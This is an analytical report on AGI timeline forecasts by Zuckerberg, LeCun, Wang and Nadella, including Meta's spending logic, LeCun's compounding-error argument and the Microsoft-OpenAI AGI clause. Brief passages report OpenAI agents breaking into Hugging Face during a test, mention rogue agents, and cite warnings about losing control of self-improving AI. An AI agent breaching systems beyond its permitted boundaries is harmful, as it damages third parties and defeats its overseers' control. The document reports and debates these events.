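Meta's essay of 10 August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, is somewhat more specific than the letter. Zuckerberg writes of "superintelligence beyond human capacity" and argues that its greatest contribution will be invention, not automation. He expects AI to spend weeks or months at a time testing scientific hypotheses, and everyone to have a tutor "with a PhD in every subject". In his more modest examples from his own life, his agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and orders ingredients.

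The later part of the essay is about a much more powerful kind of system. Zuckerberg worries that once AI can improve itself without help, any lab that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to this will fall behind. He writes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity and become stronger than all its rivals combined. He proposes spreading AI widely, so that people and companies with competing interests keep each other in check, and using most computing power for people's own goals.

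Zuckerberg doesn't make clear which of these systems he expects people to have "in the next few years". He refers to creating and discovering "extraordinary new things", which suggests more than a recipe planner. But AI was already making some discoveries in 2026, and an AI can exceed human ability in chemistry while remaining worse than an office manager at running an office. Predicting superintelligence in the usual sense would be a much bigger claim, which he doesn't clearly make.

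The contrast with automation is also less clear than he suggests. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that Meta's biggest AI business is Advantage+, a set of tools that automates the work of people who buy advertising. By mid-2026, advertisers were spending through it at a rate of more than $75 billion a year. Zuckerberg would probably reply with the economic argument in his essay. He writes that computing power will always be limited, so if people can use it to invent very valuable things, they'll do that rather than automate existing jobs. That argument holds only if invention earns more than automation, which has so far earned Meta a lot of money.

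### The forecasts that have dates

Zuckerberg's most testable forecasts are about programming. According to Fortune (2025), he said in January 2025 that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". In April he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI research within 12 to 18 months, which means by October 2026 at the latest. Also in April, he set out an expectation for the whole company, reported under the headline *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026* (Mauran).

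AI coding progressed in the direction Zuckerberg predicted, and by July 2026 he was describing coding as the first field in which AI agents had really taken off. He didn't define what would count as a mid-level engineer, so whether any agent had reached that level by the end of 2025 depends on the definition used.

The forecasts about how much code AI will write should be easier to check, but the evidence from inside Meta is mostly about targets. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, which summarises a Business Insider report on an internal document, lists several. In one large division, 65% of engineers were supposed to write more than 75% of their code using AI in the first half of 2026. A machine-learning group aimed for 50% to 80% "AI-assisted" code by February, but a senior manager there said, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Targets don't show what engineers did, and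 "AI-assisted" can include code that a person mostly wrote. Zuckerberg told investors in July that AI was speeding up software development, but the company didn't quantify the gain, according to Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta*.

Even if AI writes most of the research code, superintelligence may not arrive much sooner. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it instant. The other 60% (choosing experiments, waiting for them to run, and interpreting the results) takes as long as before, so the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. That would help Meta a lot, but a runaway process would need AI to take over much of the remaining work too.

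His other dated forecasts are about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In January 2026 he predicted a "major AI acceleration" at Meta that year. By early July he was disappointed with the pace of Meta's work on agents, according to the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast as* (Wheatley, 2026). Later that month, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said it was "extremely unlikely" that in five years, "or whatever period of time you want", billions of people wouldn't have a personal agent working for them around the clock. Five years from the call is mid-2031, but his qualifier leaves the date nearly open.

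Meta had its own agent, Muse, on the market by October 2026. According to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a report in Chinese, Zuckerberg said on that month's earnings call that he planned to make Muse ten times as efficient in its use of computing power within a year, by October 2027, and hoped for large profits within several years.

These are forecasts about customers and costs. More than a billion people a month were already using the Meta AI assistant in October 2025, so Meta is well placed to put an agent in front of billions. The forecast could come true even if the agent isn't superintelligent.

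### The case for building early

On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (October 2025), Zuckerberg told investors that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in "5, 7 years, or longer". He didn't choose between these timelines, but argued that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases.

Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence came soon, Meta would be in an ideal position. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power to improve its feeds and advertising, which he said could already profitably use much more than they had. Meta might also sell computing power to other companies. In the worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would take some loss as the equipment aged, and slow construction until it needed more capacity.

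Some invented numbers show why this can make sense. A company can buy $100 billion of computing equipment now or wait three years. If it buys now and superintelligence comes late, the equipment loses $60 billion of its value before the company needs it for superintelligence, but using it in the advertising business earns an extra $45 billion, for a net loss of $15 billion. If the company waits and superintelligence comes soon, it misses $150 billion in profit.

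Buying now is the better bet if the chance of early arrival is greater than 15 ÷ (15 + 150), or about 9%. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of too early | Cost of too late | Build early if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare computing earns back most of its loss in value | $15 billion | $150 billion | 9% |
| Spare computing earns nothing | $60 billion | $150 billion | 29% |
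| Spare computing earns nothing, and latecomers can catch up | $60 billion | $60 billion | 50% |

In the first row, a chief executive who thought there was a 90% chance that superintelligence was many years off would still build. Meta's enormous spending is therefore weak evidence of when Zuckerberg expects superintelligence.

The argument's first assumption is that spare computing will be valuable. That looked right nine months later, in July 2026, when Zuckerberg told investors that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that other companies were offering Meta significantly more for its computing than it had paid. But AI progress supports those prices. If superintelligence turned out to be far away and customers lost interest, Meta's rivals would be selling their spare computing too, so the fallback would be weakest when Meta most needed it. Meta's advertising business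 is better protection than the resale market, because Meta can use the computing there whatever its rivals do.

It also assumes that a company loses a lot by being late. Zuckerberg is inconsistent on this. In the August 2026 essay, he writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", but also that competitors copy innovations within months. If they do, a company that builds too late might lose a year of profits and then catch up. One part of *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Zuckerberg and Wang (Cheeky Pint, 2026), is titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all", which also points towards the bottom row of the table.

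Computing power is only useful for superintelligence if the company has a good model to run on it. Zuckerberg said in the interview that at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new models, Meta decided to "write this check" for perhaps $100 billion or $200 billion. He said he had asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, treats this as an admission. But the decision follows from the argument for building early, since a company that waits to see whether its models work will build late. The gamble would look worse if the models had failed and the data centres had been useful only for slightly improving ads.

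Finally, Meta has to be able to afford being wrong. It expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and by July 2026 it expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same nine months its debt nearly tripled, from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion, although its cash reserves doubled. Slowing down later limits the loss only if Meta hasn't already committed the money. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that for 2028 and beyond Meta is preparing sites and networks first and deciding about servers later. This should help, since servers go out of date much faster than buildings.

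These are all risks to Meta, but Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, thinks the bigger risk is to everyone else. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path is "one of human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. If he's right, building early could benefit a company's shareholders while harming the public.

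### A vague term, or a vision?

When Zuckerberg set up the labs, Fortune (2025) called superintelligence "still very much a vague and theoretical concept". 10minhotel's commentary on the letter, *Decoding Zuck’s Superintelligence Memo*, compares it with his earlier manifestos, including the 2021 memo on the metaverse, and finds the same elements in each: a new era for humanity, comparisons with great inventions, huge investments and "vague timelines". Each document also appeared when Meta faced a serious competitor. This pattern is a good reason not to treat the phrase "now in sight" as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the phrase is wrong, because a company that has fallen behind may still be right about where the technology is going.

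Other critics focus on advertising, which brought in nearly 98% of Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. PPC Land found that the 6,542-word August essay never mentions it. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors mainly wanted better products that keep people engaged and sell more ads, with superintelligence as a means to that end. An assistant that knows its user deeply would be very useful to a company that sells targeted advertising, and because "superintelligence" has no fixed meaning, Meta can describe almost any improvement to its apps as a step towards it.

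Zuckerberg comes close to agreeing with the analysts. In October 2025, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked him how he balanced goals like AGI against products that make money. He replied that each new ability would be used in many products. Better reasoning, for example, would improve assistants, advertising campaigns and eventually the ranking of people's feeds. If every advance towards superintelligence earns money, Meta has little need to know how far off superintelligence is. Critics also expect Meta to exploit personal data, and that suspicion is harder to settle. Zuckerberg has promised a private mode in which not even Meta can see what people tell their agents. If most people use it, Meta will have given up much of that data.

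The best defence of the letter's lack of a date is that it describes what Meta wants to build, which doesn't require a forecast. Leaving out a date may also have been more accurate than giving one, since Zuckerberg told investors three months later that expert estimates ranged from a few years to more than seven. Musk's forecasts are easier to check, but anyone who planned around his date of 2025 would have been worse off than someone who learned from Zuckerberg's letter only that Meta planned to spend heavily.

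This defence applies to what Zuckerberg wants superintelligence to be for, but not to his claims about progress. *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It* (South, 2026) quotes him telling investors that "we're on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". To be on track, a company needs a schedule and a way to tell when it has reached its goal, and Zuckerberg has published neither. His phrase "in the next few years" is also a forecast, though a loose one. If people still can't use anything that deserves to be called superintelligence by the end of 2030, more than four years after the essay, it will be fair to say that he was wrong.

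## Why have Meta's AI leaders disagreed about the timeline?

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the industry's main technology, the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, couldn't get there. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in which LeCun claimed that LLMs "are doomed". LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer since June 2025, thinks superintelligence is arriving.

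LeCun and Wang disagree about what LLMs can do and about what an AI has to do to count as intelligent. LeCun's tests include clearing a dinner table, while Wang is thinking of AI that does AI research.

### What LeCun and Wang predict

LeCun gave his clearest forecast in a lecture on 1 April 2026, a few months after he left Meta. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that AI is on "a good path towards human intelligence", but not yet there. His forecast rules out human-level AI before April 2031. He reasons that in 70 years of AI research, the problem has always turned out to be harder than researchers thought.

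In his lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), LeCun writes that "there is no question that machines will eventually surpass humans". He dislikes the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialized. He defines intelligence as the ability to do new tasks with little or no training. For example, a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without any training, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. LeCun points out that robots are far from matching the ten-year-old.

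Wang made his forecast in a post on X on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Wang as writing that AI models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough" to take over all AI research. Wang sees the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

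Wang's threshold for superintelligence is unclear. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) summarises it as AI that can surpass top humans in science, problem-solving and technology. But according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), the same post also mentions superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". An AI could reach the first level while falling far short of the second, and nobody knows how to measure "1000x smarter".

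Wang doesn't give a date either. He wrote that what people do in the next year will matter a great deal for the future, which is a deadline for people to act rather than a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. After a backlash, he added that "this path is not inevitable". LeCun's forecast will be wrong if human-level AI exists by April 2031, but Wang's warning is harder to test, because if superintelligence never arrives he can say that people heeded it.

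### World models and planning

An LLM learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge amount of text. LeCun's first objection is that text contains too little information about the world. His slides compare an LLM's training data with what a young child sees. A typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. By this count, the child has already seen 110 trillion bytes, more than the LLM was trained on.

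LeCun used nearly the same figures in an interview clip described in a 30 November report by IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) ("Yann LeCun: AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence"). He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment earlier, while a physics textbook summarizes centuries of observation in a few million bytes. Children who are born blind miss nearly all of the 110 trillion bytes and still develop human intelligence. LeCun's conclusion also applies only to text, but AI companies now train their leading models on images and the results of running code too.

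LeCun's second objection applies to those models too. Predicting the next token works for text because there are a limited number of tokens. Video has no short list of possible next frames, and a system trying to predict every pixel tends to produce a blur. He would rather train a system to predict an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable details. If someone pushes a glass off a table, the system should predict that it will fall and probably break, but not where each splinter will land.

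LeCun wants to use this kind of prediction to build a *world model*, an internal model that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that will follow. With a world model, an AI can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that best achieves its goal. He thinks today's LLM-based agents mostly skip this step and go straight from a situation to an action that resembles ones in their training. At Brown he called this "a very bad way to produce an action" and said it might be dangerous.

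Agents can partly avoid the problem in software. An agent can run a program, read the error message, undo the change and try something else, so it doesn't need to predict the result accurately when testing is this easy. A robot in a kitchen can't do the same, because it can't undo breaking a plate. LeCun's objection is therefore strongest for physical work, which Musk left out of his most recent forecast.

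World models haven't passed LeCun's tests yet either. His slides describe V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model that learned from a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun writes that the V-JEPA approach has learned "some level of common sense", but he still asks where his domestic robot is. If machines mainly lacked visual data, that much video should have taken them further. LeCun could be right that LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence even if world models don't either.

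### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is mathematical. LLMs are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), LeCun pictures all the correct answers to a question as a tree. Each token either stays on a branch or leaves the tree.

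Let *e* be the probability that a token leaves the tree. The first token stays on the tree with probability 1 − *e*. If errors are independent, the first two both stay on it with probability (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*), and all *n* tokens do with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If an answer that leaves the tree can't return to it, this is also the probability that the whole answer is correct. The same formula applies to an agent's actions if each step can ruin the task.

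| Chance of error at each step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 500-step task less than once in a hundred attempts. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate *e*, but argues that it can't eliminate it, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

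If the formula is right, cutting the error rate to a hundredth lets an agent work about a hundred times as long with the same chance of success, as the two 37% entries show. How soon agents can do month-long projects would then depend on how fast the error rate falls, which the formula doesn't predict.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the system cannot recover from them, as Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. LeCun has been open about the first assumption. According to PPC Land, his slide for a seminar at New York University included the words "assuming independence of errors", though he also called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on it. He told Fridman that independence was a strong assumption.

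The formula's accuracy depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems in ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1%, the same as in the table's first row. Yet it finishes 90% of 500-step tasks, where the formula gives 0.7%, because all its errors fall on the other 10% of tasks.

An agent's ability to recover from mistakes matters just as much. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes, the rate of lasting errors drops to 0.05%, and its chance of finishing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 78%. Fridman suggested to LeCun that LLMs might correct themselves in this way. An agent can also retry the whole task. If each attempt independently has a 0.7% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time, and a perfect checker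 could identify it.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper by Majumdar (2026), gives LeCun some support. Majumdar argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability because the prompt never fully determines the right answer, and that writing token by token lowers the ceiling further. But the rate depends on how closely the tokens in that kind of answer depend on one another, so no single value of *e* applies to every task. Giving the model more context can also close part of the gap.

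Errors can also build up in LeCun's alternative, because it plans several steps ahead by feeding each prediction of its world model back in to make the next one. His solution is to plan at several levels. For a trip from his office in New York to Paris, the top level plans only a couple of steps, such as reaching the airport and catching a plane, and lower levels work out how to find a taxi. If a plan has five large steps, each with a 1% error rate, it succeeds about 95% of the time. But LLM agents can also divide a long task into a few large parts, so this doesn't by itself favour world models.

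### What AI did in 2026, and LeCun's answer

The Riemann proof was probably the longest piece of AI reasoning that anyone had checked by late 2026. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and found every step valid.

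The length is partly a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he had made the proof long on purpose and that most of it was probably unnecessary. If only one line in a thousand was needed, that leaves 17,000. If each of those lines independently had a 1% chance of error and Claude couldn't fix mistakes, the probability of getting them all right would have more than 70 zeros after the decimal point. For an even chance, Claude's error rate would have to be only about one line in 25,000.

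Claude presumably didn't need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects invalid steps and Claude can then try to repair them. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that Claude also had months of expert guidance from Alpöge, and thinks current AI couldn't have done the work alone. So the proof tells us little about Claude's error rate or how long it can work alone. But it does show that very long chains of reasoning can succeed with reliable checking, which the simple formula leaves out.

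The day-long programming tasks that agents often finished by late 2026 are a more ordinary case, and software, too, comes with cheap tests.

LeCun can accept all of this, because he already grants that LLMs are good with symbols. His slides list writing code and winning mathematics competitions among the things AI can do. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals", such as video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). When Gamble asked him about today's models that year in *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that they were useful, but said "Absolutely no" to the idea that they would reach human-level intelligence.

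That answer lets LeCun keep his view of LLMs and the physical world, but it concedes a lot. In his slides, he also asks why AI can't solve a new problem on first seeing it, by searching for a solution. AI can now do this in mathematics, at least with an expert's guidance. LeCun's opponent in a debate covered by The Decoder noted that models were solving Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data.

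His comments on agents are harder to reconcile with his theory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had built leaky barriers around them. He may be right about the barriers, but breaking into another company's systems takes a series of dependent steps, and agents that couldn't plan at all would have struggled to do it.

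Wang's forecast depends on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like clearing a table. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks it's like mathematics. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

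Researchers can test whether a new model is better than the old one, but this is far slower and more expensive than checking a proof because they may have to train a large model first. Wang accepts part of this when he lists experimentation among the remaining obstacles. Even an AI that had every good idea in the field would have to wait for computers to test them.

If Wang is right about research, LeCun's date could be too late even if LeCun is right about LLMs. An AI that could do all AI research could presumably invent whatever LLMs lack, including better world models, and might do so before 2031. LeCun's date depends on LLMs being unable to do that research, or on experiments in the physical world being too slow. His argument about clearing tables doesn't show that either is true.

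### How the disagreement ended

LeCun joined Meta in 2013 as founding director of its research lab, FAIR, and became chief AI scientist in 2018, according to Brown University's *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture*. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models to a lukewarm reception. Zuckerberg called Wang for advice, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo recommending a small team of exceptional researchers and a willingness to start from scratch, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). By the end of June, Wang was running Meta's AI work.

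In November 2025, LeCun told Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta, as Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup that builds world models and has raised $1.03 billion, according to Quartz. LeCun says he left to build a different kind of AI, which he had been advocating for years, though the order of events would also fit Wang's arrival having pushed him out.

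Since then, the two have moved further apart. At Brown, LeCun called the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", although it is behind hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue agents, and called warnings from Amodei and Altman that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Seven weeks later, Wang warned that humanity would struggle to keep control of AI that improves itself without limits.

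Both men have a financial stake in the answer. LeCun's AMI Labs is worth much more if LLMs are a dead end. Wang leads a project on which Meta is spending over $100 billion, and he has said that the chief financial officer, Susan Li, repeatedly warned him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". But LeCun held his view while Meta was paying him and before AMI existed, so the financial explanation is weaker in his case. Wang's post was an odd way to promote Meta's work, since it credited a rival's model with the breakthrough and led to calls to stop labs like his.

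### What "Meta's view" means

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive was saying that superintelligence was in sight, while its chief scientist was saying that the main technology would fail to achieve it. A date averaged from their views would not have reflected what either man believed.

Zuckerberg controls Meta's budget and used it to back Wang and LLMs, which suggests that Wang has prevailed. But Zuckerberg also argued that building early makes sense even if superintelligence is many years away, so his decision is clearer evidence of which technology he chose than of when he expects it to succeed.

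Meta's public statements have become more uniform partly because LeCun, a sceptic, left for another employer, so the change doesn't necessarily show growing confidence. His departure didn't affect the strength of his arguments. Views can become more uniform this way at any AI company, because researchers who doubt its approach have a good reason to leave and those who believe in it have a good reason to join. Agreement among a lab's current leaders is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who haven't chosen to work there.

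## What would Satya Nadella accept as AGI?

In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the real test of AGI was the world economy growing by 10% a year, which is more than three times its usual rate. He didn't say when he expected that to happen. An AI that can do any office job could exist for many years without passing his test, because growth also depends on how quickly companies put the AI to use.

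When Nadella proposed the test, Microsoft had a large financial stake in how AGI was defined. Under their contract, Microsoft would lose some of its rights if OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI had the power to decide whether it had.

### The 10% test

In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether it would take AGI for Microsoft's yearly AI revenue to grow from $13 billion to $130 billion. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was economic growth, and that if people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, it ought to produce that kind of growth. He called it "just nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves, and added, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

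So the 10% figure is for the whole world. For rich countries, he mentioned 5% after inflation. He gave these numbers off the cuff, after saying he isn't an economist, and also mentioned 7% without explaining what it referred to.

Nadella mistakenly said that rich countries' growth of about 2% a year is zero after inflation. The usual growth figures already exclude inflation, so it's unclear whether his 10% for the world includes it. If it does, ordinary growth of 3% and inflation of 7% would pass the test without making anyone better off than usual, so the test only makes sense if the 10% is growth after inflation.

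The comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't fit Nadella's growth number either. Economic historians put Britain's growth in those decades at only around 1% to 2% a year, which would have failed his test. That growth transformed the country because it continued for so long.

His reasons for using growth as the measure are better than the number he chose. He expects the companies that use AI, not the ones that make it, to be the biggest winners, so he wants a measure that includes the users. He also worries about AI companies "hyping" themselves by pointing to how much they have built. He prefers to watch what customers pay to run AI models, because that shows whether last year's spending is meeting real demand.

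### How fast 10% is

An economy that grows 10% a year is about 2.6 times as big after ten years (1.1¹⁰). The table applies the same calculation to other growth rates, starting from a world economy of $100 trillion, the round figure Patel used.

| Yearly growth after inflation | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, typical of rich countries | 35 years | $122 trillion |
| 3%, roughly the world's recent rate | 23 years | $134 trillion |
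| 5%, Nadella's figure for rich countries | 14 years | $163 trillion |
| 10%, Nadella's figure for the world | 7 years | $259 trillion |

A single country can grow this fast without AGI. China grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades, largely by moving people from farms to factories and adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. The world as a whole has no richer economy to catch up with, so 10% growth worldwide would be much better evidence that something new was happening.

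Patel thought 10% growth would take something like AGI. That much growth would add about $10 trillion in the first year, and he put the world's total wages at around $60 trillion, so AI would have to replace or assist a large share of all labour.

Two simple growth models with invented numbers show how large a share. In the first, AI takes over all work done on computers. Suppose this work accounts for half of all wages, or 30% of the economy. If AI does it for free, and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining work and is just as productive there, the world can produce about 1.43 times as much (1 ÷ 0.7). This gain happens only once, so its effect on growth depends on how long the takeover takes.

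| Time for AI to take over all computer work | Extra growth per year | Total growth per year, if the usual rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.4 percentage points | 10.6% |
| 10 years | 3.6 percentage points | 6.7% |
| 20 years | 1.8 percentage points | 4.9% |

The same AI passes Nadella's test if companies adopt it in five years but fails if they take ten. Even in the first row, growth falls back to 3% after the five years.

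Growth can stay at 10% only if something keeps compounding. In the second model, which economists call an AK model, machines do every job, including building more machines, so output depends only on how many machines there are. Suppose the world invests 25% of its output in new machines each year and 5% of the old ones wear out. If it takes $3 of machines to produce $1 of output a year, the economy grows by 25% ÷ 3 − 5%, or about 3.3% a year. If it takes only $1.50 of machines, growth is about 11.7%. So in this model, AI and robots that can do everything lead to 10% growth only if they are also cheap compared with what they produce.

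### What the test gets right and what it misses

Nadella's test is very hard to game. An AI company can train a model to do well on a particular exam, but it can't make the world economy grow by 10% without many people buying things they want. One weakness is that building data centres counts as economic output whether or not anyone uses them. But the four American hyperscalers plan to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, which is only about 0.65% of a $100 trillion economy, so a building boom alone wouldn't come close to passing the test. Nadella also ruled this out in principle when he said that growth "can't just be supply-side".

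Nadella's test is much worse at detecting AGI early. An AI that passed Hassabis's Einstein Test by working out general relativity would be extraordinary, but the theory had little economic use until satellite navigation, more than half a century after Einstein published it.

Nadella explained to Patel why he expects a delay. Before email and spreadsheets, he said, a multinational company made its sales forecasts by sending faxes around, and someone typed up the numbers in time for the next quarter. Computers sped this up only after companies changed the whole process so that everyone edited a shared spreadsheet. He expects AI to need the same kind of reorganization in sales, finance and supply chains, and thinks it will take time.

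He also thinks the law might be the biggest limit. Someone has to be liable when an AI does harm, and he told Patel that no society will let a person get away with saying "AI did that." Until the law settles who is responsible, companies will hold back from giving AI much authority, however capable it is. He sees a political limit too, because he doesn't think a democracy can stay stable if owners of capital earn money from AI and workers don't.

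These limits could keep growth low for years after AI is good enough to do most jobs. Measured economic output also leaves out most of the value of free things. If a free AI tutor replaces a person who charged $40 an hour, the pupil may learn just as much, but measured output falls by $40 an hour until the tutor finds other work and the family spends the savings.

A company deciding how many data centres to build can reasonably use Nadella's test, because it needs to know whether customers will pay. The test is a poor one for a government that wants to prepare for AGI, because AI would already have changed a large part of the economy by the time growth reached 10%.

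Nadella also objects to definitions of AGI based on doing all mental work, because he thinks such work isn't fixed. If an AI sorts his email, he has the new job of reviewing the drafts it picks out, and if it learns to do that too, "there will be a third thing". Patel replied that horses are still useful on some terrain, but nobody employs millions of them any more. Nadella's argument shows that people could keep finding new work, but not that anyone would pay them a decent wage for it. If an AI learned each new job faster than people could, people would have little to do, however many new jobs appeared.

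### Why the definition was worth billions

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

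The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That definition leaves open questions such as how to count kinds of work and whether physical jobs are included. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had met the definition, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early.

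The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Willison, who relays the report, thinks an agreement like this needs a more concrete definition than OpenAI's usual one.

A profit test is more concrete, but it doesn't measure intelligence. A narrow AI that was very good at selling advertising could pass it, while an AI that outperformed every scientist could fail if OpenAI gave it away. It's also far easier to pass than Nadella's test, because even $100 billion in a single year would be only 0.1% of a $100 trillion world economy. The systems also only had to be able to generate the profits, not actually earn them, so people could dispute the forecasts.

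The profit test made sense for Microsoft because it stopped OpenAI from using a laboratory result to cut Microsoft off before OpenAI's investors had a chance to earn their money. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and its planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nadella testified in the trial that the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported.

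Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal in October 2025. According to Microsoft's announcement (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement doesn't name the panel's members or specify what test they would use. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models that came after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although that access was due to expire after 2030 anyway.

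The new deal also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, which the old one had barred. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared it, the models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies set well above what the leading models of the day needed. Suleyman's superintelligence team started the following month.

The panel may never have had any work to do. On 27 April 2026, six months after creating it, the companies announced new terms, the latest they have published. OpenAI's revenue-share payments now continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

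| Terms | What counts as AGI, and who decides | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, as judged by OpenAI | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | The same |
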